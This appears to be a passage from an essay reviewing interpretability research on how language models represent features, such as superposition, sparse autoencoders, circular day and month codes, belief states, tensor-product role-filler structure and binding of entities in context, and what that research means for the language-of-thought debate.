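Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1,0) and the direction for "happy" is (1,1). A text about a happy cat produces the activity (2,1). The probe (1,−1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 for "cat", and the probe (0,1) gives 1 for "happy". For a happy text with no cat, the activity is (1,1) and the "cat" probe gives 0. These are the same vectors that unbound the subject and object in the tensor product example, and they work in both cases because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

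Two units allow exact readings of only two features, and a language model presumably needs far more features than it has units. It can represent that many if small errors in the readings are acceptable. In a space with many dimensions, directions chosen at random are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two such directions, each of length 1, is typically about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of units, so with 4,096 units it is about 1/64, or 0.016. If 20 other features are active at full strength, their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to about √20 × 0.016 = 0.07 in size. A probe for an absent feature then reads roughly 0.07 or −0.07 instead of 0, which is easy to distinguish from 1.

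Researchers call this superposition. It concerns features that share units in a pattern of activity, whereas superpositional storage concerns facts that share weights.

Superposition works only if few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active, the number of units needed for linear reading grows roughly as k² log m. So for a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units. But doubling k takes about four times as many units with linear reading, and only about twice as many with nonlinear methods. The second claim is therefore stronger than the first, and a network could satisfy the first without satisfying the second.

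### From a vector to a list

If activity is a sum of features, researchers would like to recover the list of features from the sum. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activity vectors from as few directions as possible. It minimises

‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

where x is the activity vector, D is a dictionary with one direction for each feature, and z lists how active each feature is. The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, R(z) penalises long lists, for example by counting the active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The autoencoder computes z from x with weighted sums, and sets any negative results to zero.

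For example, suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). The vector (3,4) is exactly 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. If λ is 0.1 and R counts active features, the penalty is 0.2 for using two features and 0.1 for using one, so training favors the single feature. The autoencoder learns its features during training, and researchers name them afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them.

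In the best-known result, which McCoy and colleagues cite, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the network's output kept returning to the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output as well as being detectable by a probe, but strengthening a feature this much provides little evidence about what it does at ordinary levels.

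### Circles that networks use, and some they don't

Some researchers take the linear hypothesis to mean that every feature has a single direction, while others take it to mean only that features add together and scale, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged the first version in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A single direction suits a quantity such as size, but it would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are adjacent days.

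Grouping dictionary features with similar directions and plotting the activity each group reconstructed revealed circles in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order. Mistral solved 31 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar problems with months. A test of whether the circle mattered moved the activity at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything else at that word to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activity there with activity from a problem about the other day. GPT-2 had the circles too but solved only 8 of the day problems and 10 of the month problems, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

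*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. Transplanting activity from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Transplanting activity from a question about months into an unrelated sum made the model complete the sum with 14, or sometimes 114. In 63% of the cases where the model gave the wrong month, this method showed that it had still computed the right sum.

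The model does the addition itself using circles that represent numbers. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so the circle records the last digit. A circle with a period of 2 distinguishes odd from even. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in one layer. The model also uses these units for days, hours and ordinary sums. These results are compatible with the earlier experiment, which showed that later layers read the day from its circle but did not show how they did the arithmetic.

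Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained the same model to place its number codes more exactly on these circles, without training it on the answers. Its accuracy on questions about months rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as after ordinary training on the answers (71.9%). But when they copied only the adjusted positions into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Training towards the ideal shape must have changed something else that the model needed, so a description of the circles is good enough to guide training but leaves out part of the mechanism.

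### A ring or seven separate points

If the days of the week lie on a circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday may also mean something. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very late on Monday" shifted the activity towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

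They also tested the gaps between days on the ring. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activity halfway to the next day, and the model's predicted time changed by about a minute. An equally large move along the difference between "late" and "early" changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that expressed doubt between two days didn't fill the gaps either, because they moved the activity towards the centre of the ring, along the line for one of the days.

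When Gupta and colleagues moved the activity around the ring in equal steps near the start of the network, the later layers responded weakly close to each day and strongly between days. This is roughly how a digital code behaves, in the sense relevant to Piccinini's argument, because small changes in activity have little effect until they approach a boundary. But part of the pattern is due to the weekday names being seven separate words. Continuous quantities such as colour may behave differently.

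### Counting along a curve

Character counts are closer to a continuous quantity. To break lines correctly in fixed-width text, a model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives whole words or pieces of words. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The average activity for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. The curve therefore did not lie along a single direction, even though a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect.

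Ten features from a dictionary of 10 million described the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells. They think the curve is a compromise, because one direction would not separate neighbouring counts well enough and 150 perpendicular directions would take up too much of the space. The model computes how much room is left by rotating the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the line is nearly full.

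To test this, they used a text whose next word, "aluminum", would not fit on the line. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activity with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing that part harmed the model's predictions of line breaks much more than its other predictions.

### An ideal observer's probabilities

In these examples, researchers found a shape and then tried to explain it, whereas in work on hidden states they derive a shape from theory and then look for it. For example, a source might repeat a cycle of three symbols, with a 0, then a 1, then a digit chosen at random. Its hidden state is its place in the cycle. An observer who knows the cycle but starts reading at an unknown point can calculate how likely each state is.

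| Symbols read | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random digit is due | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers call the probability distribution over the three hidden states of the symbols' source a belief state. A network can have a belief state in this sense without having any propositional attitudes, such as the belief that something is so.

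In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a three-state source. A belief state assigns a probability to each of the three states. Because these probabilities add up to 1, each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states for this source form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activity of 64 units to the three probabilities, and the resulting points reproduced the fractal. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

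The first and third rows of the table give the same chance for the next symbol but different chances for later ones. Using another source with many such cases, Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states well (R² of 0.95) and distances between next-symbol probabilities poorly (R² of 0.31). So the network kept distinctions it didn't need for predicting the next symbol, although it had been trained only to do that. This supports the state-space view more strongly than most findings of similar shapes, because the theory specified the shape beforehand.

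In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models that had not been trained on such sources. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 sources, 30 of them new. Probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. When the researchers inserted a different belief state at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those that state implied. Inserting an unrelated belief state did not have this effect.

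However, the edits may have worked only by changing the probability of each next symbol, which is a weighted sum of the belief state. One model's predictions were also typically no better than those an observer could make from the last three to five letters, so it apparently didn't use all the information the probes found. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a network trained on text with a hidden variable also tracked the probabilities of the variable's eight states. But a control network that had seen the same states without learning how they follow one another came within about 0.08 of that network's R².

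The process that generates a network's training data can also consist of independent parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent processes into single symbols, so the data didn't show which part of a symbol came from which process. Representing every joint state would take 242 dimensions, while representing each process separately takes only 10 in total. The trained networks used about 10, even when they had room for all 242.

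Separate codes can lose information. Suppose an observer knows that one of two fruits is red and the other green, but not which is which. A separate code for each fruit records that it has an even chance of being red, but omits the fact that the two colors differ. When the processes were linked in ways that separate codes can't capture, the networks still learned separate codes first and added dimensions later. So training can divide a representation into parts without anyone building them in. But the five parts are fixed, whereas a network that understands sentences has to put new fillers into roles.

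### How good the lists are

By 2025 researchers had begun to ask whether sparse autoencoders do anything that simpler methods can't. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used them to detect concepts when data was scarce, one class had few examples, labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. They also seemed promising for other tasks, such as finding misleading correlations in a dataset, but simple methods turned out to achieve similar results.

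This is less damaging if the purpose is to find concepts nobody thought to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line-breaking with probes and interventions alone and made little progress. They had been training probes for the wrong quantities, and they used the dictionary features to find the right ones.

A more serious problem for the debate about thought is that a dictionary can perform well on the usual tests without containing features that another training run would reproduce (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). If two equally good dictionaries divide a concept differently, it is hard to regard either one's features as the discrete constituents of a language of thought.

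In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point to a mismatch between the straight directions that autoencoders learn and the curved shapes they have to describe. One dictionary may describe a circle with a few directions that together span its plane, while another uses a dozen features for short arcs. Both can rebuild the activity accurately. They found that autoencoders often mix the two methods and produce overlapping fragments. This would also explain why strengthening a single feature often works badly, since it pushes the activity off the curve. The team recovered known shapes in artificial data by grouping features that tended to be active together or to exclude each other.

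Their explanation moves the unit of analysis from the feature to the shape, which fits Churchland's view better than Fodor's. It may not apply everywhere, because if Gupta and colleagues are right about weekdays, a list of seven features describes them better than a ring does.

### Which feature belongs to which object

Even a perfect dictionary of features would not solve the binding problem. If a network's activity is only the sum of the directions for red, green, apple and pear, no autoencoder can recover which fruit is red. A network that correctly identifies the red fruit must have more than this sum in its activity.

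Defenders of the linear hypothesis can reply that combinations such as "red apple" or "cats as subject" have their own features. McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely because the network would need an enormous vocabulary of concepts. With 100 colours, 1,000 kinds of object and 10 sizes, it would need 1,110 features to represent each property separately, but a million to represent every combination.

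Superposition makes the reply more plausible than these figures suggest. The number of units needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so a million features need only about twice as many units as 1,110 features do, if the same number are active at once. A more serious objection is that giving each combination its own unrelated direction would be a conjunctive code, which leaves systematicity unexplained.

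But the directions for combinations may be related. A network could build "red apple" from "red" and "apple" by a general rule, such as Smolensky's multiplication. A sparse autoencoder might then list "red apple", "green apple" and "red pear" as three dictionary entries, without showing that they share parts. Finding such entries therefore doesn't show whether a network has structured representations. Researchers have to test whether the directions for different combinations are related in a regular way, as McCoy and colleagues have done.

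## Role and filler structure found in trained networks

If a network builds its representations of "red apple" and "green pear" by one general rule, a formula with one vector for each item and one for each role should be able to reproduce them. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, used this idea to test whether ordinary networks learn to encode structure as tensor products through training alone. Smolensky had shown in 1990 that someone could design a network to encode structure this way.

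### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Their method, which they call DISCOVER, has three steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs and decide what the fillers and roles are. In the list Q M Z, the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be first, second and third.
2. Record the vector that the trained network produces for each input. Then fit the formula W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b to these vectors, adjusting the fillers' vectors, the roles' vectors, W and b until the results are as close as possible to the network's own.
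3. For new inputs, put the formula's vector in place of the network's and let the rest of the network run without further training. Count how often the output is still entirely correct.

W is a grid of numbers that resizes, stretches and rotates the tensor product, and b shifts it. Without them, the formula could match a network only if both happened to use the same coordinates, just as heights recorded in feet match the same heights in metres only after conversion.

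A network can compute almost anything, but the formula is much more limited. If the roles count from the left, for example, the vectors for any letters must obey

Q M Z − Q S + V S = V M Z

because Q in first place and S in second place cancel out. Many possible codes would break this rule, so a close match is informative.

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and applied it to recurrent networks that manipulated lists of up to six digits. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs when the formula supplied the vector. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends of the list.

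| Task | Roles count from the left | From the right | From both ends | Same role for every digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 0 |
| Reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Interleave | 27 | 18 | 99 | 0 |
| Sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 89 |

Giving every digit the same role produces a "bag of words", which records the digits in a list but not their positions. That was nearly enough for sorting, where the original order doesn't matter, but useless for the other tasks. McCoy and colleagues concluded in 2018 that networks learn structure only when their task requires it. They also tested four networks that encoded English sentences, and a bag of words approximated most of them fairly well, so the good evidence for tensor products at that point came only from toy problems.

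### Reversing a list of letters

In the 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues returned to list reversal with letters. They trained ten copies of a recurrent network in which an encoder compresses the list into 64 numbers and a decoder writes the reversed list from those numbers alone. All ten reversed new lists perfectly, so the 64 numbers had to contain both the letters and their order.

The best roles gave each item's position from both ends of the list, so that M in Q M Z C was second from the left and third from the right. When a formula with these roles replaced the encoder, the decoder was still right on at least 99.98% of new lists in every copy of the network. Positions counted only from the right worked nearly as well, positions counted only from the left worked poorly, and a bag of words, which ignores order, failed.

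They repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks. Roles based on a letter's position counted from both ends gave an average accuracy of at least 97.3% in each of the 12 combinations, and more than 99% in all but one. A scheme that identified each letter's position by its two neighbours always did worse, although it had 729 roles to adjust instead of 21. The high accuracy therefore doesn't come simply from having more adjustable numbers.

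These results also don't prove that the networks count from both ends. Roles that count from both ends contain all the information in roles that count only from the right, so the formula would match a network that only counted from the right just as well. A successful substitution shows that the formula includes everything the decoder needs, but the formula may include more. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they wanted to know whether any tensor product would fit, and did not try to find the smallest one.

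### What a full stop contains

Language models are harder to test because they have no single vector for a sentence. Each layer produces one vector for every word, part of a word or punctuation mark. McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, the first position at which the model has received the whole sentence. For each of seven models, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector.

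The decoders made no mistakes on sentences like "The spy helped the poet". They also made none when they received vectors computed from a formula with the roles of subject, verb and object.

The researchers also used longer sentences, with features such as relative clauses and passives, to compare roles based on word order with roles based on grammar. Word order fitted much better, even when they trained new decoders to write out a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead of its words. So the full stop seems to hold something like a numbered list of words. Such a list has roles and fillers, but it is not a very promising format for thoughts, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs are chased by cats" express the same thought with the nouns in different places.

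The experiment also leaves open whether the language models use this list, since the decoders were not part of them.

### GPT-OSS on six tasks

To deal with this, McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, and let the model itself produce the answers. They gave it six tasks:

- Arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- Choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises, such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters"
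- Predicting the output of a short Python program
- Turning a sentence into the passive
- Turning a sentence into the present tense
- Turning a sentence into a question

The formula supplied the vectors at all 25 layers for every part of the prompt that could differ between problems. The best roles described a word's place in the problem, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter of list x". Each word's vector also had to include the words before it, and the role of each earlier word depended on both that word and the current one. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, "tall" could have one role in the vector for "poet", which it describes, and another in the vector for "spy".

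With these roles, GPT-OSS did almost as well as it had with its own vectors. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Formulas that built each word's vector from that word alone did worse on every task. But in the three grammar tasks, roles based on word order came close to the best result, so these substitutions are weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

The researchers wrote the rules that assigned the roles, using what they knew about arithmetic, logic, Python and English, so the formula received each problem with its structure already worked out. In the earlier *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos and colleagues had a program find the roles by itself, but for a recurrent network trained on SCAN's short commands. A simple symbolic program could do any of the six GPT-OSS tasks perfectly.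 Nobody knows the full set of roles for ordinary conversation or an essay.

### Moving "polite"

Because the formula is a sum, researchers can edit part of a representation by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists" to put into the present tense. In the model's representation of the sentence, they subtracted the vector for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the vector for "polite" as the subject's adjective. The model then responded as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

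They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. On average, 90.3% of the edits produced the intended answer. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8% of the time, even though one of the verbs then had to change from singular to plural. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time.

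The edits usually had to change the vectors of many words, because the formula puts "polite" into the vector of every word that follows it. Editing only the target word's vector worked almost as well for replacing a filler, but much less often for changing a role. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's vector and spreads information about structure across the sentence.

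A further experiment tested whether such edits merely change a word's number in the sequence. Compare these two changes:

- "The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian" → "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the *popular* librarian"
- "The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian" → "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the *popular* librarian"

In both sentences, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth, but the grammatical change is different. If GPT-OSS represented only word order, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. In sentences with prepositional phrases like these, the sentence's own edit worked at least 94% of the time, and the other sentence's edit worked at most 7% of the time. In sentences with relative clauses, the other sentence's edit worked up to 61% of the time. So grammar clearly affects the result, though word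 order seems to contribute too.

Eliminativists, who think psychology can do without inner symbols, will struggle to explain why an edit based on the right role works while a very similar edit based on the wrong role usually fails.

### Separate codes for every pair

None of this rules out a conjunctive code, because the formula could also fit a network with unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. Suppose two fillers have the vectors (1,0) and (0,1), and two roles have the same vectors. Each filler-role pair's tensor product then has a 1 in a different cell and zeros elsewhere, and W can map each cell to any vector. With enough cells, the formula becomes a list with a separate entry for each pair.

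McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the formula again with some pairs missing. In the letter tasks, for instance, they fitted it only to lists without C in third place, then tested it on lists with C there. If the network represents C and third place separately, the missing pair can be predicted from lists with C in other places and lists with other letters in third place. Those lists would provide no information about the missing pair if the network had an unrelated vector for each pair.

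Some guesses would still be right by luck. A formula that has learned all but n of the pairs in a list could place the other letters correctly and leave n letters for n empty places. Only one of the n! ways to fill the places is right, so the chance of success is

1/n!

or 1/2 for two missing pairs, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. This is a generous baseline, because it assumes that the formula can at least tell which letters are left over.

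The method also passed a check on two networks whose codes the researchers had chosen, one using tensor products and the other a random vector for each pair. The formula fitted both networks well when no pairs were missing, but it handled missing pairs only in the network that used tensor products.

In the trained networks, accuracy on lists and sentences with several missing pairs was usually far above the baseline. Exceptions included a transformer that interleaved letters, the first layer of some language models, and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. On the arithmetic examples used to tune the method, with two missing pairs, GPT-OSS scored 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the other five tasks it scored at least 94%. Noise can also cause such a failure, so the low score doesn't prove that the structure is absent. But there is little evidence that GPT-OSS combines roles and fillers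 systematically in arithmetic, although substitutions and edits worked well there.

For some networks, the test succeeded only after the researchers added a penalty that encouraged the formula to use fewer dimensions. In three language models, the penalty raised accuracy with five missing pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The penalty acts only on the formula, so it does not force this result. If a network's vectors for the missing pairs were unrelated to the rest, a simpler formula could not predict them.

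This result bears most directly on the language of thought. It is evidence of role-filler independence, because an item's representation in one role could be predicted from its representations in other roles.

### Four tools and one formula

Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that tensor products also explain why several popular methods for studying networks work. They fitted one formula per model, or one per layer for some tests, to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", and derived each method from the formula.

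A probe for the subject recovers the same information as unbinding the subject role. Zhang and McCoy construct such a probe without training it by reversing W, unbinding the subject role and comparing the result with the vector for each noun. In EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the constructed probe identified 100% of subjects, compared with 99.8% for a trained probe. In ModernBERT, it identified 89.6%, compared with 99.3% for a trained probe. The probe for objects uses the same noun vectors, which is some evidence that the model also uses the same noun vectors for both roles.

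They also constructed sparse autoencoders with one feature for each role-filler pair, such as "actor as subject". The autoencoders reconstructed the activity in six models with an average R² of 0.96. The features share parts that the dictionary doesn't show.

The formula also accounts for analogies between sentences, since replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject adds the same vector whatever the rest of the sentence is. It also predicted how the model's activity would differ between two sentences, and edits based on that prediction had almost exactly the same effect as copying in activity from a second run of the model.

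Zhang and McCoy also report that the formula explained at least 90% of the variation in models designed to encode sentences, but only 64% to 74% in the three language models, even though the sentences differed only in subject, verb and object. Substitution tests can miss the unexplained variation because they measure only what a task needs. This variation could be irrelevant to meaning, or it could be where the models go beyond simple roles and fillers.

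Their small recurrent networks also show that a probe can miss information a network still has. In a network that reversed lists perfectly, a trained probe identified the first item only 58.7% of the time, yet the network gave the right answer in 99.96% of cases when the formula supplied its vectors.

### Nearly symbolic

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks have abilities that once counted among the best evidence for symbols in the mind, such as combining ideas and learning quickly. McCoy and colleagues think networks succeed at these tasks partly because they develop symbols of their own, so they don't take this success to show that psychology no longer needs symbols. They favour Smolensky's limitivism, on which networks implement a symbol system only approximately.

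They point out that the edits to GPT-OSS succeeded 90.3% of the time, whereas edits to a true symbol system should always succeed. This is weak evidence that GPT-OSS is not a true symbol system, because an edit can also fail if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the formula imperfectly.

McCoy and colleagues' better evidence comes from the decoders that reconstructed complex sentences from a full stop. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, a decoder trained only on the model's real vectors was right 71% of the time with those vectors and 96% of the time with the formula's. They infer that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure, that the decoder learned to rely on it, and that the formula supplies a clean version.

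That explanation is plausible, and it is striking that the decoder did better with vectors it had never encountered. But the formula has an advantage because it receives every word and position directly. If GPT-OSS has partly lost a word by the time it reaches the full stop, the formula restores it. A classical system with an unreliable memory would produce the same gap between 71% and 96%. The result therefore shows that the network's structure is imperfect, but not that the imperfection is the kind limitivists expect.

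Limitivists also need to specify what the limit is. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether networks would become more symbolic with more training, greater size, higher numerical precision or less noise. Comparing models of different sizes would test the effect of size. Researchers could also use the role vectors that DISCOVER finds to check whether networks confuse similar roles, as limitivists expect.

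Both sides of the older debate can draw on the study. It supports what Chalmers calls the representational thesis, that thoughts have reusable parts, at least for the tasks it covers. It provides much less evidence about his computational thesis, that thinking consists of manipulating those parts as symbols, because DISCOVER doesn't show how networks build these representations or what later layers do with them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. The method also can't distinguish tensor products from related codes such as Plate's holographic representations, because the same formula can reproduce those codes with a suitable W. That matters less for the dispute with Fodor, because all these codes bind fillers to roles by some form of multiplication and add the results.

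### Structure without generalisation

Many networks failed on SCAN and COGS, which is odd if networks represent roles and fillers separately. A network that represents them separately should be able to combine its vector for "hedgehog" with its vector for the object role, even if "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in training.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic representations only for combinations that appeared in their training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early program that learned a vector for each word. Its vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", came close to its vector for "queen". But training adjusted each word's vector individually. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right position, however orderly the others were.

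Their own test of missing pairs is compatible with this, because they withheld pairs when fitting the formula but not when training the networks. The test shows that the combinations a network was trained on are related in a regular way, but it doesn't show how the network handles new combinations.

The comparison with word2vec is limited because most networks compute a sentence's representation using weights that many words share, rather than looking it up in a list. After sufficiently varied training, Li and Webb's networks handled items in roles those items had never filled before. The suggestion may therefore describe networks trained on too little variety better than it describes networks in general.

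DISCOVER could help settle this. Researchers could train a network without examples of "hedgehog" as an object, fit the formula to its other representations, and use the formula to predict the missing one. If the network fails on "hedgehog" as an object but succeeds when given the predicted vector, its later layers can use the combination, but the network fails to build it. If it still fails with the predicted vector, those layers have learned to process only familiar combinations.

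## How language models keep track of what goes with what

McCoy and colleagues described the structure in a network's representations, but not how the network uses it. Other researchers have studied this with simple problems. For example, if box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries, which fruit is in box B?

A language model can't have learned the answer in training, because the pairing exists only in this prompt. It has to record in its activity that the banana goes with box B, and retrieve that information when it reaches the question. In a transformer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words' vectors to later ones, and something has to direct them to "banana" rather than "apple".

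### A tag on each member of a pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach matching tags, which they called binding IDs, to things that belong together. In their main task, a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city one of them lives in. On their hypothesis, the model adds the tags to the words' vectors:

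- Alice + person tag 1, France + country tag 1
- Bob + person tag 2, Thailand + country tag 2

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his and names its capital.

Addition can work here because each word keeps its own vector, whereas it failed for "cats chase dogs" because it combined every word into a single sum.

To test the hypothesis, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between tag 1 and tag 2 by averaging over many prompts, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. In the model LLaMA-30B, they added this difference to one vector and subtracted it from another, which should swap the tags. The table shows how often the model still answered as the original text implied.

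| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because the two edits cancelled out. If they had merely damaged the vectors, making both should have done more harm than making one. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

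The tags also transferred between tasks. With three people and three countries, where guessing would score 33%, the model scored 88% with tags estimated from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes. It scored only 47% with tags from a task based on biographies, which had longer answers.

When Feng and Steinhardt moved two tags close together, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart. They also found that the model used a different method, which they called direct binding, for one question-answering task.

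### Tags that count

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that the tags mainly encode order of mention. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers, the boxes' vectors lay in order along one direction. Moving Box Z's vector one step in that direction made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and moving it two steps made the model answer "map".

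After six steps the model gave the seventh object, but along the way it repeated the map and skipped a coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each position in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within one range or jump over another.

Dai and colleagues used filler text to separate order of mention from position in the text. For instance, starting the prompt with "I will find out that" moves Box Z five words later, but it is still the first box mentioned.

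A single number isn't enough if each person has several attributes. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts saying, for example, that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. They asked the models which city is to Jose as Perm is to Sean. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, each city's vector encoded two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. Berlin was (2,2), for the second person and the second relation, and the cities formed a grid.

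When the researchers moved Berlin's vector around the grid, the model favoured "Berlin" most strongly while the vector was in its own cell. Larger disturbances within the grid made the model's answers much worse, but disturbances in random directions had little effect.

The number for the relation seems to follow the order in which the text introduced the relations. It stayed largely the same when the researchers shuffled the attributes of everyone after the first person, so it is not just a count of words. It also reflects meaning, since relations with similar meanings, such as hating a job and disliking one, had similar codes.

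### Three ways to find the answer

In longer lists, order tags are not enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that they combine three ways of retrieving an answer. There were ten tasks, although only two of the models did all ten. The researchers separated the mechanisms with pairs of prompts like these:

- Prompt 1: Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. What does Tim love? (Tea)
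- Prompt 2: Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea. What does Ann love? (Pie)

They copied the activity at the last word of prompt 2 into prompt 1, at a layer where the model had computed where to look but had not yet retrieved the answer. Each mechanism would then produce a different answer to prompt 1.

| Mechanism | What the copied activity specifies | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
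| Lexical | The pair with Ann in it | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism is useful, even though a model that can specify "pie" would seem to have the answer already, because attention heads can only attend to earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so it can't label Tim's vector with what he loves. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find a pointer to "Tim" in one step and follow it in a later one.

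To test whether this pointer was simply the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed prompt 2 so that Ann loved cod, which prompt 1 doesn't mention. Copying the activity at the same layer did not make the model output "cod", but copying it one layer later did. At the earlier layer, the activity apparently held something like an address, which pointed to nothing in prompt 1.

With 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were items close to the position it specified. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer was the first.

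When the mechanisms disagree, their effects roughly add up. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = bell curve centred on P + (a bonus if i = L) + (a bonus if i = R)

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The curve is wider in the middle of the list. For Gemma-2-2b on one task, the formula's probabilities matched the model's with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which was worse than the 0.5 for treating every group as equally likely, because it put all the probability on one group. The full formula is still a simplification. For example, the lexical effect was stronger when L was near P and weaker when L was near R.

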